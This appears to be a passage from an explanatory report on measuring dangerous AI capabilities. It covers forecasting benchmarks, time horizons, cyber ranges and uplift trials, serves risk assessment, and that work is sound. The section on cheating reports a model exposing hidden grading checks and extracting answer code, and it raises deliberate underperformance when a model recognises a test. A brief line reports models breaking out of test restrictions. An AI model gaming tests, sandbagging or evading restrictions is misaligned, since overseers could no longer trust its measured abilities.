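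Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to convincingly beating the market. Cassi's average Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better (p = 0.017). Other people had singled out these two before Dominus ran the analysis, so it is reasonable to consider their results without the correction. The superforecasters' figure covers only 57 questions. They had also seen the market prices, and one wrote that the current price of 36 percent seemed about right. Copying the market therefore can't account for Cassi's result, and a warning about relying on the market applies to the superforecasters too.

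Most other systems got nearly all their accuracy on market questions from the market price. The institute runs its own plain models, which have no search tools, both with and without market prices. Their typical index on market questions was 51.5 without prices, barely above the 50 for always answering 50 percent, and 68.1 with them, still below the 70.9 for submitting the price unchanged. Vaticinus Research reached a similar conclusion in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), and found that superforecasters added far more information in the one round available. That preprint appeared in June, before the institute announced Cassi's lead on market questions.

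Dominus also found that half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100, which means the crowd already regarded the answer as nearly settled. Good results on such questions are weak evidence that a system can predict events that are still in doubt.

### Bots against professionals

FutureEval, a competition run by the forecasting site Metaculus, avoids several of these problems. In the spring 2026 season (Wilson 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*), ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions also given to AI systems, or "bots". The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus hid those forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. It chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions and combined their forecasts into a team forecast.

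For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did, for example 49 percent instead of 60. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the record so far:

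| Season | Bot team's average score | Did the professionals win by a significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so it is no evidence that the professionals are better. The most skilled individuals may still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. Bots took four of the top ten places, though, up from one in the spring. After the two seasons of 2026, Good Judgment's July argument that Metaculus's professionals always won by a large margin no longer holds.

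*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots also held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, in August 2026. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He compares such tournament results to exhibition matches, but no longer thinks anyone can dismiss the machines. FutureEval is stronger evidence because the professionals answered recent questions, worked together and kept their forecasts from the bots. An assessor should assume that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions like these.

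### From predicting events to choosing actions

Like hacking skill, expert-level forecasting makes the most difference to users who previously lacked it. A gang could never have hired a team of superforecasters. Hiring one costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as the blogger Scott Alexander notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). De Neufville estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Specialised systems still forecast best, but Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind.

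Tournament questions are mostly about whether something will happen, while a planner wants a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if they take a particular action. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he consulted expected gradual improvement but thought that AI still trailed the best superforecasters.

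Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose some hospitals have seen signs of an attempted break-in and others have not. Hiring a security team halves a hospital's risk, from 60 to 30 percent in the first group and from 10 to 5 percent in the second. Only the first group hires one. A forecaster who doesn't know about the warning signs will correctly predict break-ins at 30 percent of hospitals that hire a team and 10 percent of those that don't. If a manager in the first group took this as a reason not to hire, the hospital's risk would double from 30 to 60 percent.

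The manager needs a causal forecast, which predicts what the choice itself would change. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, claims in *Introducing Decision Forecasts* to provide these when a single person makes the decision, the forecaster has the full context, the decision comes soon, and it is hard to reverse. A gang choosing when to strike might meet these conditions, but it would rarely know everything that matters about its target.

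Public tournaments hardly test causal forecasts because only one course of events takes place. If a government raises a tax, nobody can observe the same year without the increase. The first version of ForecastBench came a little closer by pairing questions, such as whether the stock market would reach a record and whether there would be a recession, and asking for the probability of each combination of outcomes. Those probabilities can be used to calculate how likely a record is if there is a recession, but they don't show whether one event causes the other.

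The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, to replay history with one thing changed. Researchers load a saved game, give a player 500 extra gold, for example, and run both the original and altered versions. They then ask a model to forecast the altered game and compare its answer with what happens. In one pilot reported in *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), Anthropic's older model Claude Opus 4.5 forecast much less accurately when the question included a real change to the game. Adding an "if" clause that changed nothing barely affected its score, so the wording probably didn't cause the drop. The pilot was small, and results from a game may not carry over to the real world, but it tested whether a model can predict the effects of a change, which a planner needs to do.

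In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to forecast a range of possible values for quantities that grow at an accelerating rate but may suddenly change course, as epidemics and financial bubbles do. More capable models gave worse forecasts on these tasks, a weakness that average scores on yes-or-no questions can hide. An assessor therefore can't assume that a system with a high ForecastBench score would correctly predict how far an outbreak will spread.

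Forecasts about AI have gone wrong in a similar way. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical questions, before the end of the year, and it did. Events given a 5 percent chance should happen one time in 20, so that miss alone proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance.

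Opponents make planning harder still, because they respond to the plan. A system might learn from old records that a hospital's technicians rarely check their alarms on Sundays. That forecast could hold for the first attack but fail for the second because the hospital has since hired Sunday staff. A planner needs to predict that change too, and how the hospital will respond when the attacks move to Mondays. In a forecasting tournament, by contrast, entering a forecast of riots or inflation doesn't change the outcome.

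### What a hostile user would gain

A criminal can't make money from a forecast that only matches the market price, which is all the system managed in the Financial Times test. But most questions that matter to an attacker have no market price. Nobody trades on whether a particular hospital will pay a ransom, how soon an official will notice a missing shipment or which ally will support a country after an invasion. For these questions, an assessor should look at how well a system forecasts without a price to copy. The plain models' index of 51.5 understates how well an attacker's system would forecast, since a serious attacker would use one with search tools.

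How much such forecasts help an attacker depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. Suppose three of ten hospitals would pay a ransom. A gang that can attack only one, chosen at random, has a 30 percent chance of being paid. If a forecasting system raises that chance to 60 percent, it doubles the gang's expected income. But if the gang can attack all ten with little extra effort, it will find the three that pay without forecasts. Forecasts therefore help most when the attacker can make few attempts or when failure would have serious consequences, as it would for a terrorist cell that expects arrest after one failed plot or a government that fears retaliation.

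De Neufville points out that a single probability is of little use to someone making a decision, who also needs to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it. An AI system can answer those questions at any hour, for as many alternatives as the user can think of. A tournament score doesn't measure this help, so it can understate what a user gains as well as overstate it.

A better test would be an exercise against a live opponent, using a simulated computer network or a harmless business negotiation. Each planning team would propose two courses of action and forecast the result of each. A coin toss would decide which one the team carried out. Over many trials, this removes the problem of the worried hospitals, because hidden circumstances can no longer influence the choice. The opponent would see the result and could change methods before the next round. Some teams would have the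 AI system, while others would have only the search engines and market prices already available to them.

The testers would then record how accurate the forecasts were and how often the plans worked. If the forecasts were accurate in the first round but got worse as the defenders adapted, the system would have learned the defenders' habits but could not predict how they would change. If the teams with the system forecast better but succeeded no more often, something other than poor prediction had limited their success.

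## Measuring what a system can do on its own

A plan needs good forecasts and someone or something able to carry it out. An agent may predict correctly that a hospital will pay a ransom if it loses its backups, yet be unable to log in to the server that holds them. Testers measure the ability to carry out a plan by giving the system a goal and the means to act, then checking whether it reaches the goal without help.

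### Optimisation power

In theory, a single number could express how well any system steers. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to calculate it. List every possible outcome, rank them by how much the system prefers each one, and count those at least as good as the outcome it achieved. Then:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

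The result is in bits, and each extra bit means that the system hit a target half as large.

Suppose a server has 20 security settings, each either on or off, and an agent tries to get as many right as possible. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. If the agent gets all 20 right, only one combination is as good, so its optimisation power is 20 bits. If it gets 18 right, 211 combinations are at least as good (190 with 18 right, 20 with 19 and one with all 20). That is about one in 4,970, or 12.3 bits. A program that tosses a coin for each setting will typically get about ten right. About 59 percent of combinations have at least ten right, so it scores less than one bit.

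Nobody can do this sum for a goal such as making a hospital pay a ransom, because nobody can list everything that might happen instead. The tester would also need to know how likely each outcome was without the system. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, assumes a "default distribution" that gives these probabilities, but people would disagree about what it should be for most real events. Yudkowsky conceded that exact values can't be calculated for the vast majority of real problems and offered the measure as an ideal to compare practical methods with.

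One reader pointed out that the formula ignores how many attempts the system needed and depends heavily on the size of the problem. An agent gets 20 bits for choosing 20 easy settings correctly and 40 bits for choosing 40, even though the larger task takes no more skill. Another reader observed that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely things, so the score describes the system together with its resources. This matters less when assessing danger, since a rich agent can do more harm than a poor one.

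Yudkowsky added that measuring how impressive a solution is to people requires facts about people, such as which solutions they find obvious. The most widely used practical tests use such facts, rating a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to do it.

### Time horizons

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's measure, the time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. If one expert takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long.

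METR then connects the AI model to a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and shows it the results of each step. The resulting agent attempts every task six times, and in most cases a program checks whether it succeeded. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. Suppose an agent has h = 4 hours and b = 1. Its chance of success is 50 percent on a four-hour task, 20 percent on a 16-hour task and 80 percent on a one-hour task, so its 80 percent horizon is one hour.

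A four-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person four hours. It doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for that long, as METR (2026) stressed in a January note on the measure's limits, and the agent usually finishes much faster than a person would. The person in the comparison is new to the project, so an employee who already knows it might do the same work in less time.

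An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length, even when that length is close to its horizon. An agent running GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would not help an attacker who needs the agent to complete one of the tasks it always fails.

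METR counts only work that people can't easily divide into independent parts, so it treats solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An assessor therefore can't judge the risk of large-scale harm from an agent's time horizon alone. A criminal who sends a separate fraudulent message to each of 10,000 people needs an agent that can do a very short task cheaply. A long horizon matters for operations such as working through an unfamiliar network, where each step depends on what the attacker found in the previous one.

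The curve also assumes that doubling the time a task takes humans always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

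### When a test runs out of hard tasks

Horizons have grown so fast that METR has struggled to keep its tests difficult enough. Its first results, published in March 2025, showed that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, describes a larger set of tasks, with 31 lasting at least eight hours, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the others would take.

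In January 2026, when the longest 50 percent horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too low, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. The 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate, the range of values reasonably compatible with the results, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

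METR next estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The technology news site The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR now warns that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable. When a model passes nearly every long task, there are few failures to show where its ability ends, so one or two results can change the estimate a great deal. *How to game the METR plot* had already identified this problem in the older, smaller task set.

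Testers call this saturation, and it affects other fields too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released later in 2026, gives scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 100 percent on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. A perfect score shows that a model has reached the limit of what the test can measure but not how far it exceeds that limit, which is what an assessor most needs to know about a dangerous skill.

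On November 20, 2026, METR published results from a new set of much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Drawing on news reports about the update, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. Most of the human times in the new set are again estimates.

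That weakness affects the level of the horizons more than their growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's figures under different assumptions about the human times. If the recorded times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as experts typically differ from one another, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, since their failures suggest that the tasks are harder than the successful times imply. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger experts, which could affect the doubling time, but this remains untested.

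### Simulated attacks on computer networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for one of the most dangerous kinds of independent work. In its cybersecurity tasks, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. It reports the 80 percent horizon. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 16 minutes when AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. (Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes.)

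In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Horizons would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. If any single model is left out, the later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

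Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either estimate predicted, but saturation makes it hard to say by how much. AISI had only six tasks estimated at more than eight hours, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded at all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

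The institute also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to complete a whole attack. Each resembles a small company's network, and the model starts with access to one part of it. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. These Mythos Preview results came from a newer version of the model, after an earlier version had done less well in the institute's tests. A developer can therefore raise a dangerous capability considerably without releasing a model under a new name, and an assessor who tested the first version would have to test again.

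Whether a 30 percent success rate is good enough depends on the consequences of failure. If failed attempts have no consequences, an attacker who tries five times has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A hospital using the same agent to repair its network could not accept seven failures in ten. The 80 percent horizon is therefore a better measure of how useful an agent is to a careful employer than of how dangerous it is when a criminal can keep trying.

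Failures usually have consequences on a real network, where an alarm may bring a technician who closes the way in. Nobody was defending AISI's ranges, so the results show that a model can carry out a long series of dependent steps, but not that it could do so while someone was trying to stop it. AISI is adding active defences to its newer ranges. Stronger models have also overtaken the ones tested, so the results are better read as a minimum for what AI could do by the end of 2026.

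### Prompts, tools and token budgets

Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of a model. Before running its main test, METR tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold, and fixes failures unrelated to ability, such as the model calling a tool in the wrong format.

Testing software can affect the result. When METR moved from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which AISI developed, two of the five models it compared did significantly worse, apparently because Vivaria's prompts or tools had suited them better. Changing the software affected estimated horizons much less than changing the tasks. With the new tasks and software together, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while an early version of GPT-4's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Although the models themselves had not changed, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened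 from 165 to 131 days because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose.

A token budget can matter much more. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps its horizons comparable over time, because without it the newest models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. But the limit also makes those models look weaker than they are. On the cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and expects that performance would improve further with more. Recent models gain the most from a larger budget, so a low limit hides the most ability in the models that an assessor should worry about. To measure a trend, an assessor should use results with a fixed budget. To judge what a state agency could do with a model, the assessor should use a budget that such an agency could afford.

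Training can inflate a score. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of METR's longer tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, which developers were already using to train their models. Even if the developers weren't trying to improve their METR scores, practice on similar problems would raise a model's horizon on the test by more than it raised its ability at other work.

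### Cheating and recognising a test

Some models exploit the test instead of doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one case the model's submissions contained code to reveal the hidden checks that would grade its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

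| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the general trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

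Its usual rule makes sense for judging whether an agent can do honest work, because an employer who wants a working program has no use for stolen test answers. But the rule can hide evidence of danger. An agent that gets around a test's restrictions, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face, has shown a skill that a hacker needs. Counting every such attempt as a success would also mislead, since stealing the answer to a 20-hour programming task may take much less skill than solving it. An assessor should therefore record how the agent cheated and judge the cheating as a separate task.

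METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, which would make its score too low. METR reported no evidence that this model had done so. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's written reasoning, where testers can look for signs of such a plan, but a model might hold back without writing down why. A high score is easier to trust in this respect, because a model can't deliberately perform above its ability.

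### Test scores and real work

Even an honest score on a well-designed test may not carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while most jobs involve other people, unstated expectations and results that no program can grade. In earlier research, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse again when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

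*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of test scores.

METR's November update found a similar pattern. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on programming and mathematics because software can check each answer at once. That is much harder for a task such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. But the gap is narrowing. Faisal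 writes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above the bar at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

Records from inside the companies cover a wider range of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines what happened when the company's researchers gave tasks to agents, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the main figures. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Better models may not explain all of the improvement, because researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate. Success varied greatly by type of job. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents failed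 at 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) used such records to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He found that test scores would suggest an 80 percent horizon 33 times as long as the one on real tasks at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google. By Faisal's account, the real horizons were only 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

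A rough calculation gives a similar figure for OpenAI. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the October success rates, with the two groups of tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their midpoints on a logarithmic scale), gives an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of about 2.2 hours. The horizons are so far apart because the curve is nearly flat. Doubling the length of the task reduced success only from 46 to 35 percent, so much of the failure must have had causes other than length.

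One possible cause, which Naam discusses in an addendum, is that some of the tasks were impossible. Suppose one in five real tasks is impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment is wrong. A perfect agent would then succeed at most 80 percent of the time on tasks of any length, and its 80 percent horizon would not measure its ability. Naam also had to estimate the test horizons from Epoch's index instead of using METR's measurements. His multiples are therefore weak evidence of the exact gap. But a 50 percent horizon of about two hours on real tasks is far below the working week that METR found on its own tasks.

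An assessor can't divide every test horizon by the same fixed number, because harmful work varies in the same way as honest work. In much of a computer attack, an agent gets clear and immediate feedback, such as whether a program has opened the server, and can try again if it fails. Test scores should be a fairly good guide to those steps. They are a poorer guide to how well the agent can decide which of a company's thousands of files are worth stealing, or whether a technician's silence means that he has noticed nothing. If an operation depends on such judgments, an agent with a one-week horizon could still fail on the first day, unless a person makes them for it.

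### Acting in the physical world

All of these tests take place on a computer, where an agent's actions are commands and text. They don't measure whether an AI system could control a robot or work in a laboratory.

Reliability matters more when a plan has several physical steps. A robot that has to complete five steps in a row would succeed about 77 percent of the time if it had a 95 percent chance at each step, but only about 8 percent of the time if it had a 60 percent chance. Physical mistakes can also be harder to undo, as with a spilled chemical compared to a mistyped command. If an attack requires laboratory work, such as making a pathogen, an agent's long time horizon on software tasks is no reason to assume that it could replace a person in the laboratory.

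## Measuring how much a system helps a person cause harm

An AI system that can't replace a person in the laboratory may still make that person better at the work. Testers call this help uplift, defined as how much the system increases an actor's ability to cause harm beyond what they could do with the tools they already have. They measure it against a baseline, which is how well similar people do without the system. Suppose 30 of 100 novices complete a task with a chatbot. The chatbot has added almost nothing if 28 of 100 similar novices complete the task with a search engine, but a great deal if only two do.

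### What each actor is still missing

The ladders and gates in Musheno's CSIS article help explain why uplift differs so much between actors. The danger depends on what an actor still lacks after getting help from AI.

In a computer attack, AI can supply most of what an attacker needs. A novice who could never break into a hospital's network gains that skill, though he still has to collect the ransom without getting caught. An expert mainly gains speed, and a state agency gains scale. But AI may increase the number of capable attackers more than it strengthens any one of them. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. Better security has made major worm attacks so difficult that the recent ones have come from states. According to the report, many other actors would probably take advantage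 if AI lowered the skill barrier.

In biology, a novice lacks knowledge, practice, a laboratory and materials. A model can supply much of the knowledge and can help with practice by explaining what went wrong, but the novice still needs the rest. An expert with a laboratory may need only one piece of advice from outside her specialty. Musheno gives an example from August 2026, when researchers used AI to design thousands of candidate viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The work took experts, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening, so the AI helped people who were already highly capable.

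*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds the insider, an employee who can get around a laboratory's checks because the laboratory trusts him. It also argues that a state may gain little in relative terms, because it can already do so much, yet gain more in absolute terms. For example, if AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 1 percent, it multiplies that chance by ten but adds only 0.9 percentage points. If AI raises a state's chance from 60 to 70 percent, it multiplies that chance by only about 1.2 but adds ten points. Testers should therefore report each kind of actor's success rates with and without AI, not just the ratio between them.

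### Why advice does not supply fissile material

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the form a bomb requires, and concentrating it takes an industrial plant. Plutonium comes from reactors, and separating it from used fuel takes another plant. A chatbot or an encyclopedia can explain these facts but cannot supply the material.

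Better advice hardly changes the chance that a person working alone will build a nuclear weapon. Neither a novice nor a physicist who understands bombs would have uranium or an enrichment plant, and neither would have much hope of building a plant unnoticed. Biological weapons are different because living material can reproduce and much of the equipment has ordinary uses in hospitals and universities.

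A state with reactors, engineers and factories already has much of what individuals lack. According to CSIS, David Allison and Stephen Herzog argued in September 2025 that AI could lower the remaining knowledge barriers for such states. It might help them run enrichment plants, analyse reactors, simulate designs, buy equipment and pass specialised knowledge to new staff. It might also make a secret programme harder to detect. A state would still need the machinery to produce uranium, but AI advice could help one that has it do so sooner.

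Inspectors could benefit as well. The International Atomic Energy Agency is exploring machine learning for analyzing satellite images and data it collects from nuclear sites, although Musheno warns that commercial AI may advance faster than international monitoring. These are arguments about plausible effects rather than measurements, because nobody can run a controlled experiment comparing governments that build a bomb with AI to governments that build one without it.

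### Choosing the harm, the actor and the task

For many other harms, testers can run a trial. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sets out a framework for doing so. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model would help novice criminals lock a hospital's files. The testers need recruits who have never broken into a network, and must decide how much time, money and equipment a real novice would have. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results of such studies depend heavily on the people and resources involved. A trial could overestimate what most criminals would achieve if the recruits were computer science students, or underestimate it if they were bored volunteers.

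The testers then need a harmless task to stand in for the crime. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practices among leading AI developers, describes two approaches. Testers can examine one bottleneck, a step that experts believe stops most attackers, or they can simulate a large part of the attack from beginning to end. The first takes fewer resources but depends on the experts having picked the right step. For the hospital, a copy of its network without patients would make a realistic simulation. In biology, the testers have to replace a dangerous organism with a harmless one and hope that working with it is similar enough.

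Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to calculate how well a harmless task can stand in for a harmful one when measuring uplift. They would describe tasks by features such as complexity, required knowledge and materials, calculate how similar two tasks are, and check whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. In their worked example, which uses assumed values, a stand-in with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88 percent chance of being a valid guide, but one with a similarity of zero still has a 68 percent chance. Real trials would have to supply better values, and even then nobody could ethically check whether uplift on harmless tasks predicts uplift on the harmful one.

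### Groups and baselines

Next, the testers assign recruits to groups at random, so that the most determined people don't all end up with the AI. They could instead have everyone attempt the task both with and without the AI, as Meta did in a cybersecurity trial with 62 of its own volunteers. That needs fewer people, but a volunteer who does better the second time may have improved because of practice.

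Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing at least three conditions: people without AI, people with AI, and the AI alone. Testing the AI alone helps explain any uplift. If it does as well as people who use it, they may only be passing on its answers. If it does better, those people are worsening its results, and a more skilful user could get better results from it.

The people without AI should have everything else that a real actor would have, including search engines. Keeping AI away from them is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such trials, points out that search engines now include AI answers, and that participants may use a chatbot at home or swap tips with someone in the other group. Any of these would raise the baseline and hide some of the uplift. Participants' pay also matters, because people with little reason to succeed may give up long before a determined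 attacker would.

A developer may compare its model with an older or rival AI instead of the internet. This is a sensible way to judge how much danger one more release would add, since criminals can already use the other AI. But it can miss an increase that builds up over many releases. If each of ten successive models gives 1.2 times the success rate of the one before, no single comparison looks alarming, yet the last model gives about six times the original rate.

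In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection reports a trial that used a rival's model as the baseline. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either an early version of Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help, while acknowledging a small sample and one outlying result. That conclusion goes too far because the trial had no group working without AI. Without such a group, similar results could mean either that both models help or that neither does.

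### Outcomes and sample size

The outcome a trial measures determines what the trial can show. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends separate measurements of finding information, planning an experiment, solving problems, doing the physical work and recovering from failure. A single score for a written plan covers only the first few of these.

Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift by dividing the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and 2 means performance doubled. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the AI has given people a new ability. But in a small trial, the lack of unaided successes may be due to chance. If 5 percent of novices can do a task unaided, there is a 60 percent chance that nobody in a group of ten can.

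The number of participants should depend on the smallest effect that would matter. Most research tries hardest to avoid false alarms, but here a missed danger could cost far more. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend at least 95 percent power, which means that if an effect of the chosen size exists, the trial has at least a 95 percent chance of detecting it. A standard approximation for the number of people in each group is:

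n ≈ 10.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The figure 10.8 corresponds to a test for improvement only, with 95 percent power and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If p₁ is 10 percent, a trial needs about 23 people per group to detect a rise to 50 percent, but about 270 per group to detect a rise to 20 percent.

Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect of concern. A small, cheap trial designed to detect an increase that large would usually miss a doubling, even though a doubling could matter a great deal if the harm were a pandemic. Many published trials are smaller than that. Of the nine evaluations the researchers list, four give no sample size, and two others had eight or ten people in each group.

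### Writing a protocol

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a test in which non-experts wrote protocols (laboratory instructions) for viral recovery, the process of producing a live virus from its genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who used only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

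AISI uses an AI system to grade protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. To check the scale against practice, AISI also had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory. This tested the instructions, but not whether the people who wrote them could follow them.

Odds are easy to confuse with probabilities. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 10 percent chance gives odds of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 0.52. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves: 0.52 ÷ 1.52 is about 34 percent. Someone who multiplied the probability itself by 4.7 would get 47 percent, which is much too high. The effect of the same odds ratio depends on where people start:

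| Success rate without AI | Success rate with 4.7 times the odds | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

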